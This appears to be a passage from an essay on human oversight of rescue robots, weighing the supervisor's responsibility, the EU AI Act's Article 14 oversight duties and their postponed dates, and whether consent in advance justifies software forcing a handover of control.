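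But time alone isn't enough. The pilots of Flight 447 had more than four minutes, and Elish accepts that they should have been able to recover, but their instruments made it harder. The nose was once so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Two of the pilots had also spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, with little practice at flying by hand. So the supervisor might deserve little blame even after a long warning, if her screen showed robot 5's camera but not the slope or the slipping tracks.

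The supervisor's responsibility also depends on her other duties. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) recommends checking whether an operator's role demands too much or contains a conflict. If she had to examine robot 2's picture and drive robot 5 during the same minute, whoever designed the job shares responsibility for what she neglected. The case for shared responsibility is stronger when handover is forced, because the designers also chose when she had to switch.

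### What European law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the text as of July 27, 2026, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

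- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain biometric systems. For AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, they will apply from August 2, 2028.

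Article 14 may not apply directly to robots, because the same regulation moved machinery out of the part of Annex I where it does. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. The tracked robots in the van would probably count as machinery, so their makers would have to monitor those rules.

Whether forced handover is compatible with Article 14 depends on which system the supervisor is overseeing. If it is robot 5's driving software, forced handover seems to serve the law's aim, because it lets a person override the software before it causes harm. But the program that picks robot 5 may also be a high-risk AI system. Its output is the instruction to drive robot 5, which a supervisor under forced handover can't disregard.

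A button that returns robot 5 to its software, or stops it safely, would at least let her reverse the handover. One could also argue that the words "appropriate and proportionate" allow a few seconds of compulsion in an emergency. Without such a button, forced handover seems hard to reconcile with the text, even though it puts a human at the controls.

The button would also have to be useful. Faas and colleagues argue that a "pseudo-choice", an option that can't improve the outcome, should not satisfy the law. If the supervisor's only alternative to driving robot 5 is to let it fall, the "cancel" button adds little. An eight-second veto period doesn't help either if she can't look away from robot 2 in time to use it.

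Training can teach the supervisor about automation bias and the program's mistakes, but that knowledge doesn't help her refuse when the program forces a switch of control. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on AI providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Whether the program suggests or forces a switch is part of that design.

### Agreeing in advance to lose the choice

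Supporters of forced handover can reply that a supervisor may choose to be overridden. Before the mission, she could set a rule that lets the system switch her to any robot about to fall near a person if she hasn't answered within eight seconds. The switch would then carry out a decision she made when she had time to think, which she might reasonably trust more than one she would make while absorbed in a picture.

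This consent means little unless she knows how often the program is wrong and is free to refuse. An employee who would lose her job by refusing has not really consented. Because she agrees in advance, her consent covers only what she could foresee. She could also agree to the switch without agreeing to take the blame for it, for example on condition that her employer doesn't hold her responsible for failures that follow a late handover.

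None of these experiments compared people who had agreed to an override with people who had not, so it isn't known whether consent would restore their sense of agency.

Some supervisors may also be glad not to have to choose. Restricting people's options lowered their task load in *Give Me a Choice*, and a supervisor near the end of a long shift might prefer to let the program pick the next robot. This is a better argument for forced attention than for forced handover, because a handover also requires her to drive the robot.

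The strongest reply is that a right to choose doesn't normally include a right to endanger other people. If robot 5 could slide into a rescuer at the bottom of the ramp, the supervisor's wish to feel in control is a poor reason to let it happen.

But the supervisor's refusal may also protect someone else. Suppose robot 5 has a 2% chance of killing the rescuer, and the supervisor can remove this risk by taking over. She thinks there is a 30% chance that robot 2's picture shows a survivor. If the delay caused by a takeover lowers a survivor's chance of living by one percentage point, staying with robot 2 prevents 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 expected deaths, while taking over robot 5 prevents 0.02, so the override is clearly justified. If the rubble is shifting and the delay lowers that chance by ten percentage points, staying prevents 0.03 expected deaths, and the override does more harm than good.
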